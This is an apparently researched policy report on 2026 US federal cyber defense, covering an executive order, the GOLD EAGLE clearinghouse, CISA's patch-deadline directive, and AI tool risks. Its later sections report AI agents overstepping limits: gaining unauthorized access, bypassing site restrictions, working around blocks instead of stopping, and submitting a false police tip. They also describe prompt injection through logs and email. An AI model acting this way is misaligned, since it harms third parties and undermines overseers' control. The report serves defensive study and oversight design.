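Section 2(c) is the part of the order closest to Duffy's pilots. It directs CISA to establish or expand programs that improve AI-enabled defensive tools, and to help agencies get security tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate. A covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold in the classified test, and the NSA director decides which models qualify. The section also covers states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so civilian agencies will have to share CISA's help.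 The order provides no new money and sets no deadline for agencies to have a model.

CISA had fewer people to do this work. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's proposed budget would have cut up to 766 more full-time positions, according to Axios. CISA's acting director has since told employees that the agency plans to hire.

Under section 3, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. In principle, this gives defenders time to use a new model to find software flaws before attackers have anything similar.

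Section 3 also rules out using the order to create a mandatory license for new models. But the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came less than two weeks after the signing, and by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice.

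Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework works. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details were confidential. Later that month, NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Keeping the test secret makes sense because a developer who knew the test could train a model to score below the threshold. Secrecy is harder to justify for basic facts, such as how many civilian agencies have received a model.

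### How the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse handles a flaw

The clearinghouse ordered in section 2(d) is called GOLD EAGLE. The White House announced it on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it. It was already operating when it was announced. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and Homeland Security, and that open-source software providers take part. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers often maintain it.

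The problem it addresses is easy to see in a hypothetical case. A bank, a hospital chain and a federal agency each point an AI model at the same open-source program for compressing files. All three find the same flaw and report it separately to the two volunteers who maintain the program. The order gives the clearinghouse four jobs that could help:

1. Intake: GOLD EAGLE receives the three reports and recognizes them as one flaw. It can also divide up future scanning so that the three organizations do not search the same code again.
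2. Checking: an expert or a tool confirms that the flaw is real, for example by reproducing the attack on a test machine. A false report ends here and costs the volunteers no time.
3. Ranking: the clearinghouse compares the flaw with others that await a fix. One that affects thousands of public websites should come before one in a program that few people use.
4. Distribution: the maintainers write a fix, or patch, and the clearinghouse helps to get it to the organizations that need it.

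The government can speed up the first three jobs with money and staff, but the fourth depends on other people. Only the maintainers can put a fix into the official version of their program, and each user must then install it. The order describes industry's collaboration as voluntary.

The White House said in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that intake, ranking and the coordination of scan checks had begun. It did not explain how the clearinghouse ranks flaws or say how many had been received or fixed, and no later figures are known.

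A store of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so GOLD EAGLE needs unusually good security. NSA's role raises a different concern because the agency helps defend American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and unrepaired flaws can help it do so. The order contains no rule on whether NSA may use a flaw that a company reports to the clearinghouse. A clear public rule would probably encourage more companies to report.

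Researchers already had other ways to report flaws. On 15 July, the day after the clearinghouse launched, CISA, NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The clearinghouse could add to the duplication it is supposed to remove unless it shares its reports with CISA's existing channels.

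### The new deadlines for fixing flaws

A patch protects the machines that install it, but attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who has not yet updated. AI may speed up this work so much that agencies have little time to install a patch after it comes out. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives this concern as a reason for changing the rules.

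CISA issued this binding operational directive on 10 June, eight days after the executive order. In May, officials had reportedly considered cutting some deadlines to three days, and their discussions became more intense after the reports about Mythos, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The directive replaces two older ones and sets the deadline for each flaw according to four questions:

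- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an outsider reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the software or all the information on the system, or only part?

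The four answers give 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists them all, and the table below arranges them by deadline.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known exploited, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
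| Not known exploited, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Known exploited, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Known exploited, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. "Check" means forensic triage, a quick search for signs that an attacker has already broken in. CISA explained in its announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*, that a patch fixes the flaw but generally does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in.

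An agency could install a patch within three days and still be unable to tell whether someone had broken in first. That check depends on the logs discussed in the previous section, and the first level of OMB's logging rule allows most of a system's devices to go without usable logs.

### Two flaws with different deadlines

In late October 2026, CISA gave agencies a few days, until October 29, to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Hackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that an attacker could use them to take control of a government web server without a password, though it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

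The second flaw is in libuser, a program for managing user accounts. An attacker can exploit it only after getting into the machine some other way. CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix it, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

| Question | PHP flaws on a public web server | Libuser flaw on an internal server |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited? | Yes | Yes |
| Publicly exposed? | Yes | No |
| Automatable? | Either answer gives the same deadline | No |
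| Control gained | Total | Either answer gives the same deadline |
| Deadline | 3 days, with a check for intruders | 14 days |

If nobody had ever exploited the libuser flaw, its deadline would be the next upgrade. By adding a flaw to the catalog, CISA can therefore make it urgent for an agency that had safely ignored it. The libuser flaw's identifier dates from 2015, so this can happen more than a decade after a flaw is discovered. An agency has to keep a record of every flaw it defers and check that record against each new version of the catalog.

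Most flaws that AI finds first will not be in the catalog, because no attacker has used them yet. They fall in the top two rows of the deadline table, where the deadline depends heavily on whether an attacker can automate the attack. A flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine has a deadline of 14 days if the attack needs a skilled person and three days if it can be automated. On an internal machine, the deadlines are the next upgrade and 60 days, respectively.

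AI agents are likely to move many flaws from the first group to the second. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and the network had no active defenders. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Ratings that CISA assigned when only skilled people could carry out an attack may now be wrong, so CISA should review them as well as issue new ones.

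### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

Agencies had to change their policies immediately and their procedures within 60 days. The last phase begins 180 days after 10 June, on 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). From then on, agencies must meet the deadlines in the table and keep a labeled, up-to-date inventory of every machine that outsiders can reach. CISA was already setting short deadlines before the full system took effect, as in the October order on PHP.

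No known public figures show how many agencies are ready. Agencies report the status of their flaws automatically through the CDM dashboard, and CISA must report on progress each year to the homeland security secretary, OMB and the national cyber director. The previous directive also required reports but did not penalize agencies that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

The best argument that agencies can cope comes from a test CISA ran before issuing the directive. At one large agency, 1 percent of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, CISA's Chris Butera told reporters, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. A hypothetical agency with 200,000 open vulnerabilities and the same proportions would have 2,000 to fix within three days, 78,000 within 14 or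 60 days, and 120,000 to defer. Butera expects the deferrals to free time for urgent work.

One agency may not be typical. An agency with many public websites will have more urgent flaws than one whose systems are mostly internal, and the same agency could have a much harder month when several widely used programs need fixing at once. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and now works at the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

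Past results support these doubts. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA cited, found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. These figures cover organizations in general, and agencies may do better because they were already under orders to fix KEV flaws. But going from 43 days to three would take more than working a little faster, because someone has to test the patch, approve an interruption to the service and be on duty to install it, possibly over a weekend.

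Agencies also need an answer to each of the four questions. In its directive, CISA promises to rate every CVE ID on three of them, leaving agencies to assess only their exposure. On the day CISA issued the directive, Garrity reported in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that 45.8 percent of CVE IDs had CISA's ratings for automation and impact. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings, but anyone can easily check the figure by comparing CISA's published ratings with the list of CVE IDs.

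When a flaw has no rating, FedRAMP requires cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack on it unless the companies have evidence otherwise. An agency could do the same, but it would have more work, because an unrated flaw on an internal machine would get a 60-day deadline even if the fix could safely wait for the next upgrade.

Exposure is the only factor in CISA's table that an agency can change. Taking a machine off the public internet lengthens the deadline for every flaw outside the KEV catalog. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* reports that 76.7 percent of flaws would get more time. Judging by the table, the true share is higher, because the catalog contains only a small fraction of all flaws. Either way, an agency short of staff may gain more from disconnecting machines that outsiders don't need to reach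 than from patching them faster.

To set the right deadline for fixing a flaw, an agency has to know which of its machines are exposed to the internet. CISA (2026) requires agencies to confirm their public addresses and domain names every quarter and to let CISA scan them from outside. These scans should catch some forgotten websites, but most large agencies have had problems with their CDM hardware inventories. If an inventory wrongly lists an exposed server as internal, the agency may allow 60 days to fix a flaw that should be fixed in three.

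The directive does not bind contractors directly, so CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those that run or support their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP made its new vulnerability rules mandatory for cloud services from 7 December, about six months earlier than planned. A provider that is not ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, so for up to three months some agency data will be held on services that do not meet the new rules.

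### More flaws found than fixed

By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

A steady percentage of a much larger total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026. The 2026 number may be higher, because attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws and investigators have had less time to notice. The same percentage supports CISA's approach, since an agency that could identify the dangerous 1.4 percent in advance could leave most of the rest for later. Nobody can do this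 reliably, so the directive uses exposure, automation and control as substitutes.

Large software companies can fix many flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Each agency that uses the products then has to install the updates.

Smaller projects have more trouble fixing flaws in time. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of the total were therefore marked as fixed. That figure probably understates the repairs, since some of the other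 flaws may be recent, minor or already repaired without an update to the ledger. Even if five times as many had been fixed, nearly 80 percent would remain open.

The flaws CISA finds with Mythos in the government's own code may be the hardest to track. No outside company will write the patch, so the agency needs a programmer who understands the system, and its author may have left years ago. Flaws in software that only one agency uses often have no CVE ID. The directive's ratings and the KEV catalog both rely on those identifiers, so a serious flaw without one could have no official deadline. CISA could close this gap by applying the same four questions to every flaw its own team confirms.

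Suppose an agency's programmers can repair 50 flaws a month in its software, and a model finds 600 in the first week and another 80 each month after that. Repairing the first 600 would take the programmers a year, and the list would grow by 30 a month in the meantime. A model that found flaws faster would make the list longer. But if checking shows that 40 of the first 600 are serious, the programmers can repair those in the first month. They would then need help with the others, perhaps from a model that drafts repairs, but they would still have to test each repair before installing it.

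Early access to new models helps only if the government can quickly fix the flaws it finds with them. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. In 2025, organizations typically took 43 days to fix a flaw they already knew attackers were using, and the government would have to spend part of its 30 days finding the flaws first.

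The number of flaws found is a poor measure of a pilot's success. An agency should record how many flaws its experts confirm, how many are serious, and how many days pass between discovering a flaw and installing the fix on the last affected machine. CISA already collects much of this for known flaws through CDM. It could publish the median repair time for each deadline group without naming an agency or a flaw. Within a few months, those figures would show whether the three-day deadline is realistic.

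## The risks AI tools bring into agency networks, and human oversight

A tool that searches for flaws or intruders has to read an agency's code, email or logs, and some products can also lock accounts and disconnect machines. An attacker who misled such a tool could stay hidden or make it do damage. After the March 2026 meeting, OMB recommended red teaming, in which an agency's own experts attack a tool to find its weak points. No civilian agency is known to have published results from red teaming a defensive AI tool, so most of the evidence comes from outside research and incidents at AI companies.

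### Hostile text in logs and email

An LLM receives its instructions and the material it analyzes as one stream of text, and attackers write some of that material. The sender of a malicious email chooses its words, and a person who tries to log in chooses the username that the log records. If the text resembles an instruction, the model may follow it and, for example, report that the email is safe. This is called prompt injection. A rule that counts failed logins is not vulnerable to it, because it does not interpret language.

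Developers train models to ignore such text and add filters that look for it, but an attacker can keep trying new wording. A safer approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. Canale tested one way to do this, a fixed rule that sends every alert above a set risk score to an analyst. The rule applies whatever the model has read, as long as a separate detector calculates the score.

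There are no known public figures on how well federal tools resist hostile text. An agency could measure this by giving a tool several hundred old alerts twice, once unchanged and once with harmless test instructions added, and counting the verdicts that change. A good result would apply only to the wording tested, so the red team should write new examples regularly.

### Corrupted data and changing performance

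An anomaly detector may treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder was already in the network when the agency collected the detector's training data. A tool that learns from analysts' decisions has a similar weakness, because each attack an analyst wrongly dismisses teaches it to dismiss others like it.

The main safeguards are keeping a protected copy of the logs, having a second person check a sample of the decisions the tool learns from, and including simulated attacks in every test. There is little evidence that they work in federal networks. Canale's simulation tested the effect of missing data, but not the effect of falsified data or of any protection against tampering.

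Performance can also drift without an attacker, for example when an agency moves to a new email system. The agency should therefore repeat its simulated attacks every few weeks, not only after a model update. There is some evidence that repeated tests reveal changes. Kassianik and colleagues noticed the unexplained drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's score because they had run the same questions twice.

Small changes in a tool's detection rate may be luck. A tool with a 95 percent chance of catching each attack will catch 92 or fewer out of 100 about one time in eight. If it caught only 85, something would almost certainly have changed, and the agency should stop relying on its verdicts until it knows why.

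### Tools that can reach too much

An agent that investigates alerts needs to read many logs, but it rarely needs to send email, change records or browse the open internet. If it can do these things anyway, it may act on a wrong conclusion and cause harm. The standard safeguard is least privilege, which means giving the tool its own account with only the access its task requires. Firewalls and other software outside the model block everything else.

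Telling the model what it may do is a much weaker barrier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agency could make the same error with a defensive tool. Before a pilot starts, agency staff should use the tool's own account to check what it can reach.

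In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's cyber safeguards were off and its task was to attack, so a defensive product would probably overstep less often. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

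Another safeguard checks each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a separate program that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier could suit security agents, but an agency would need to know how many harmful actions it misses and how often it interrupts legitimate work.

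### AI agents on government websites in 2026

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had reached public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to SEC systems. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research on public pages.

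Outside investigators found more aggressive behavior. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department site on 17 June. The requests included a crude, unsuccessful attempt to bypass the limits on what the site's database would return. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question from a public AI benchmark about school counselors and bullying, and there is no sign that anyone had asked them to hack. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The department saw no effect on its services.

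Cable and colleagues also found agents probing websites of the White House, several federal departments and five states, though they could not clearly link all of this to OpenAI. They found no case of an agent obtaining nonpublic data. The agents sent their requests to the Education Department through a Portuguese web archive, so the department's logs would probably show the archive's address, making it harder for a security team to find out who was responsible.

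Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed four kinds of behavior:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token; and
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of Claude's own web tool.

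Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it did not name the organizations, so outsiders cannot easily check that claim. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributed most of the behavior to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

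In the best-documented case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected pages at the time. Its instructions banned logins, purchases and several other actions but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached investigators. Police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

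These cases are relevant to federal cyber defense because the agents had ordinary goals and overstepped while pursuing them, though none was defending an agency's network and none is known to have damaged one. A defensive agent will often run into obstacles, such as a log it has no permission to read. During a trial, an agency can withhold a log and check whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a way around it.

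The police case also shows that a list of forbidden actions is a weak safeguard, because nobody can think of everything to forbid. A list of permitted actions, enforced by software outside the model, would have blocked the form without anyone having to foresee it. But if an agency limits a tool to approved websites, its filter has to check where a shortened link finally leads.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. An agency can also turn off internet access for any defensive tool that works entirely from internal logs.

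### Sensitive data that leaves the agency

Security logs contain names and network addresses, and sometimes a password that someone typed into the wrong field. When an agency sends logs to a cloud model, the vendor receives a copy, which it may store or, if the contract allows, use to train other products. A breach at the vendor could then expose the agency's data.

OMB's purchasing rules already restrict training on nonpublic data. Agencies can also limit how long a vendor keeps data, run the model on their own computers, or remove sensitive details before sending anything. Removing too much makes the tool less useful, because it has to link events that involve the same account. Software can solve this by replacing each name with a code that stays the same throughout the logs.

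Sakellariadis reported in *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (Politico, 27 January 2026) that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The story relied on four unnamed Homeland Security officials, who said that none of the documents was classified but some were labeled "for official use only". Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for other employees at the time.

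According to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, CISA said that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception granted to some employees, and that the agency still blocked the service by default. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) sent Gottumukkala eight questions on 5 February. He asked for the documents, the findings of the department's internal review, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. The answers were due on 19 February, the day Duffy announced the pilots. No public reply is known.

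According to the officials, the uploads set off several automated warnings, but the department's monitoring apparently did not stop the uploads. The block on ChatGPT could not stop them once CISA had made an exception. This is a reason for the pilots to limit what data approved users can send, as well as who can use a tool. The case is weaker evidence about the security products, because an official chose to upload these files to a public chatbot, while a monitoring tool sends data automatically, usually under a contract, and in much larger amounts.

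### Approval, the power to stop, and later review

Officials often say that AI needs human oversight without specifying what the person does. That role affects how fast a tool can act and how many people it needs.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | When a mistake can come to light | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Decides on each action before the tool takes it | Before any harm | It is slow, and people may simply agree with the tool |
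| Power to stop | Watches the tool and can halt it | After the first few actions | Someone has to be watching |
| Later review | Checks records of what the tool did | Hours or months afterward | It cannot prevent the harm |

Human approval works only if the person examines the evidence, and analysts in Bono's trial often accepted the AI agent's wrong "safe" verdicts. Human review can still be worth the delay. In Canale's simulation, it was slower than automatic containment but contained more attacks.

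Reviews done after the fact can miss incidents, even with large resources. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases of unauthorized access. The search missed some records that also involved internet access. Staff identified those records in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and this led them to a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

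The fourth case took about seven months to find. An intruder in an agency's network could do a lot in that time, so later review is a poor sole check on a tool that can act. It is better for finding patterns, such as a tool that keeps dismissing the same kind of alert.

### Whether agencies have enough people

In its account of the March meeting, OMB said human oversight "remains critical to cyber operations". It did not say which actions need human approval, so an agency where analysts approve every step and one where they read a weekly sample of the steps could both say they follow this advice.

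On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, challenged the usual advice to keep a "human in the loop". "I think that's untenable," he told a conference in Washington, explaining that cuts had left the department without the staff and contractors to follow it. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back.

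Under Rojas's conditions, agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and an agency should let them run on their own only if it manages risk well, has analyzed its networks, keeps a buffer zone between internal and outside systems, and monitors the tools continuously. Rojas and OMB both want continuous monitoring, so their positions are closer than the word "untenable" suggests, but they differ on whether a person has to take part in the work as it happens.

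Other officials are more cautious. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the CIO of Customs and Border Protection, supports keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child. In April, Tamara Lilly, who oversees cybersecurity audits at the Department of Health and Human Services, said AI systems operate "faster than our current traditional controls are effective". GovCIO Media's *5 Takeaways from CyberScape* reports that Lilly wants agencies to set clear limits on what the systems can do, who can use them and how often they run.

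Lilly's point about speed is a better argument for automation than the staff cuts are. If a control takes an hour and an attack takes minutes, more staff may not help. But a staff shortage does not make a tool more accurate or its mistakes less harmful. Rojas's conditions also require people to set the privileges, study the network and read the reports. An agency with few analysts should probably require their approval only for the actions that could do the most harm.

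### What happens when a tool locks an account

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example, where a thief opened 300 case files in four minutes, now logs opened files and uses an AI tool that can lock accounts. In a month the tool flags 100 accounts, and thieves are using 10 of them. The tool can lock an account one minute after the theft begins. An analyst needs 15 minutes to respond to a lock request, including 10 minutes of work, and rejects 80 of the 90 false alarms.

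| Result in one month | Tool locks at once | Analyst approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Files that thieves open | 750 | 3,000 |
| Employees locked out by mistake | 90 | 10 |
| Work lost, at 45 minutes per mistake | 67.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Analysts' time spent on approval | None | About 17 hours |

The analyst is too late to save any files because each theft is over in four minutes. Automatic locking prevents the theft of 2,250 files but takes about 43 more hours of staff time. If each file belongs to a different person, most agencies would probably accept the extra work.

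The result changes if one of the accounts belongs to a program that pays benefits. Locking it by mistake in the evening could delay payments to 20,000 people until the morning. The agency should therefore require an analyst's approval before locking accounts that run public services. If two of the 100 flagged accounts do, analysts would spend 20 minutes a month on approvals, which even a short-staffed agency can manage.

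For ordinary accounts, the tool could require a second proof of identity before locking them. This would take most employees about a minute, so the 90 false alarms would take 1.5 hours instead of 67.5. A thief with only the password would fail the check. The check would not stop a thief who had also taken over the employee's phone, so the tool should still lock an account if the unusual downloads continue. It must also end any open session, because blocking only new logins may leave the thief connected.

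The agency also needs a limit on how many accounts the tool can lock. Suppose an error in the device list makes every laptop look unfamiliar, and the tool starts locking 20 accounts a minute. If a supervisor notices and stops it after ten minutes, 200 employees will be locked out. With a limit of 10 locks an hour, only 10 would be locked out, and reaching the limit could trigger an alert to the supervisor. The tool could also reach the limit during a large attack, so someone must have the authority to raise it at any hour.

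## Coordinating agencies during a large cyberattack

An attacker who gets into one agency often tries the same method at others. The first agency to notice can protect the rest only if its warning reaches them in time and their staff or tools act on it. Michael Duffy's January exercise dealt with this problem.

### The January 2026 tabletop exercise

Duffy announced the exercise in September 2025 and expected to hold it within a month. MeriTalk reported that OMB was preparing it with CISA for all department-level CISOs. Duffy wanted to learn whether agencies had the right people on call and whether those people knew how to work together in a major incident. The exercise took place in January 2026, about three months late. No official explanation for the delay is known, but the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 probably ruled out the original date.

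FedScoop reported that the 60 or more participants discussed protocols, procedures, overlaps, gaps, and the weaknesses that faster and larger attacks might expose. In February, Duffy said agencies were already putting some of the ideas from the exercise into practice, but he did not say which. There is no known public report on the exercise. OMB's May 2026 logging memorandum should help agencies share evidence, but no known statement links it to the exercise.

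A discussion can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to call CISA, but it can't measure how long a warning takes to reach everyone. Measuring that would require one SOC to send a test warning and the others to record when their tools began looking for the attacker.

OMB's preferred measures also leave out coordination between agencies. At a July 2025 panel, recorded in HSDF's *Whole-of-Government Cyber Coordination and Readiness P 3 of 3*, Duffy named the average times agencies take to detect, respond to and recover from an attack. An agency could do well on all three without warning other agencies about the same attacker.

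At the same panel, Duffy was more positive about coordination than he was seven months later. At the time of the panel, attackers were exploiting a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. He said the government's investments and coordination mechanisms "have done their job", though he added that it was early. The two views are compatible. Much of the SharePoint response was telling every agency to install the same patch, which can be done by email. But an attacker who uses stolen passwords leaves different traces at each agency, so SOCs have to exchange details quickly.

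### Whether the exercise was a first

Duffy called the January meeting a "first" for the government, but federal agencies had already practiced responding to cyberattacks together for 20 years, mostly in the Cyber Storm exercises run by Homeland Security and later CISA.

| Exercise | Date | Federal participation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm II | March 2008 | 18 cabinet-level agencies |
| Cyber Storm III | September 2010 | Eight cabinet-level departments, the White House, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies |
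| Cyber Guard 15 | Summer 2015 | Military units and civilian agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Cyber Storm IX | April 2024 | 35 departments and agencies |
| Duffy's tabletop exercise | January 2026 | More than 60 cyber professionals from civilian agencies |

The early figures come from CISA's *Cyber Storm*, and eWeek's *U.S. Government, Firms Conduct International Cyber-Exercises* describes Cyber Guard. The 2024 exercise was a harder test than a discussion because participants had to simulate their response. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports that more than 2,200 people did so from their own workplaces over three days.

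Civilian agencies were also already familiar with tabletop exercises. CISA's *Federal Civilian Executive Branch Distributed Denial of Service* (2024) is a ready-made script for an exercise about an attack that floods a website with traffic. CISA had also brought government and industry together to rehearse responding to AI incidents, as described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*.

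Duffy's claim may still be true in a narrower sense, because Cyber Storm mainly concerns critical infrastructure, and its 2024 exercise simulated an attack mostly on food and agriculture. The January meeting may well have been the first at which the federal CISO gathered civilian agencies' CISOs and SOC directors to discuss an attack on their own networks.

In April 2026 the Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to discuss AI defenses in an imagined Indo-Pacific crisis and planned to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Duffy's exercise focused on how agencies work together and produced no public timetable.

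CISA planned a tenth Cyber Storm exercise for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants from critical infrastructure, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. No results are known.

### The federal playbook and reporting deadlines

CISA published the incident-response playbook for civilian agencies in November 2021, and no later edition is known. It applies when an agency has confirmed malicious activity and has either declared a major incident or cannot yet rule one out. The agency works through five stages and keeps CISA informed throughout:

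1. Before any attack, it writes a response plan, trains its staff and sets up its logs.
2. Its SOC confirms the attack and works out which systems the attacker has reached.
3. Staff save the evidence and contain the attack, for example by isolating machines or disabling accounts.
4. They remove the attacker's tools and any ways back in, then restore the systems.
5. The agency reviews what happened and fixes the weaknesses it found.

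Separate federal rules set the reporting deadlines.

| Event | Whom the agency must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that may have compromised a system | CISA | One hour after the agency's top-level security team identifies it |
| A major incident | CISA and OMB | One hour after the agency decides it is major |
| A major incident | Congress | Seven days after the agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that it occurred |

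A major incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm, for example to national security, the economy or public safety. A breach of personal data on 100,000 or more people also counts.

The one-hour deadline starts only when the top-level team identifies the incident, so an agency's regional staff could investigate for a day before telling headquarters without missing the deadline. The agency has to tell CISA but not other agencies, and no known rule sets a deadline for CISA to pass the warning on.

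A 2016 presidential directive divides the response to the largest attacks among three lead agencies. CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems, the FBI investigates the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence provides intelligence support. The National Security Council convenes a Cyber Response Group, which can recommend setting up a temporary team to coordinate the agencies involved.

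Participants in the 2024 exercise did not understand these arrangements well, and many did not know what the government would do with the information they reported. CISA and its partners rated the simulated attack "High", but the Cyber Response Group thought it should be "Severe". Some important agencies gave no rating because they lacked the resources. The exercise ended before participants could see the temporary team at work.

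### How a warning travels between agencies

In this hypothetical case, four agencies use the same contractor for their help desks. An attacker steals the contractor's remote-access password and enters agency A at 8 a.m. The attacker will try agency B at 12:30 p.m., C at 4 p.m. and D at 9 p.m. At 10 a.m., A's SOC confirms the break-in and finds the attacker's internet address and a malicious file.

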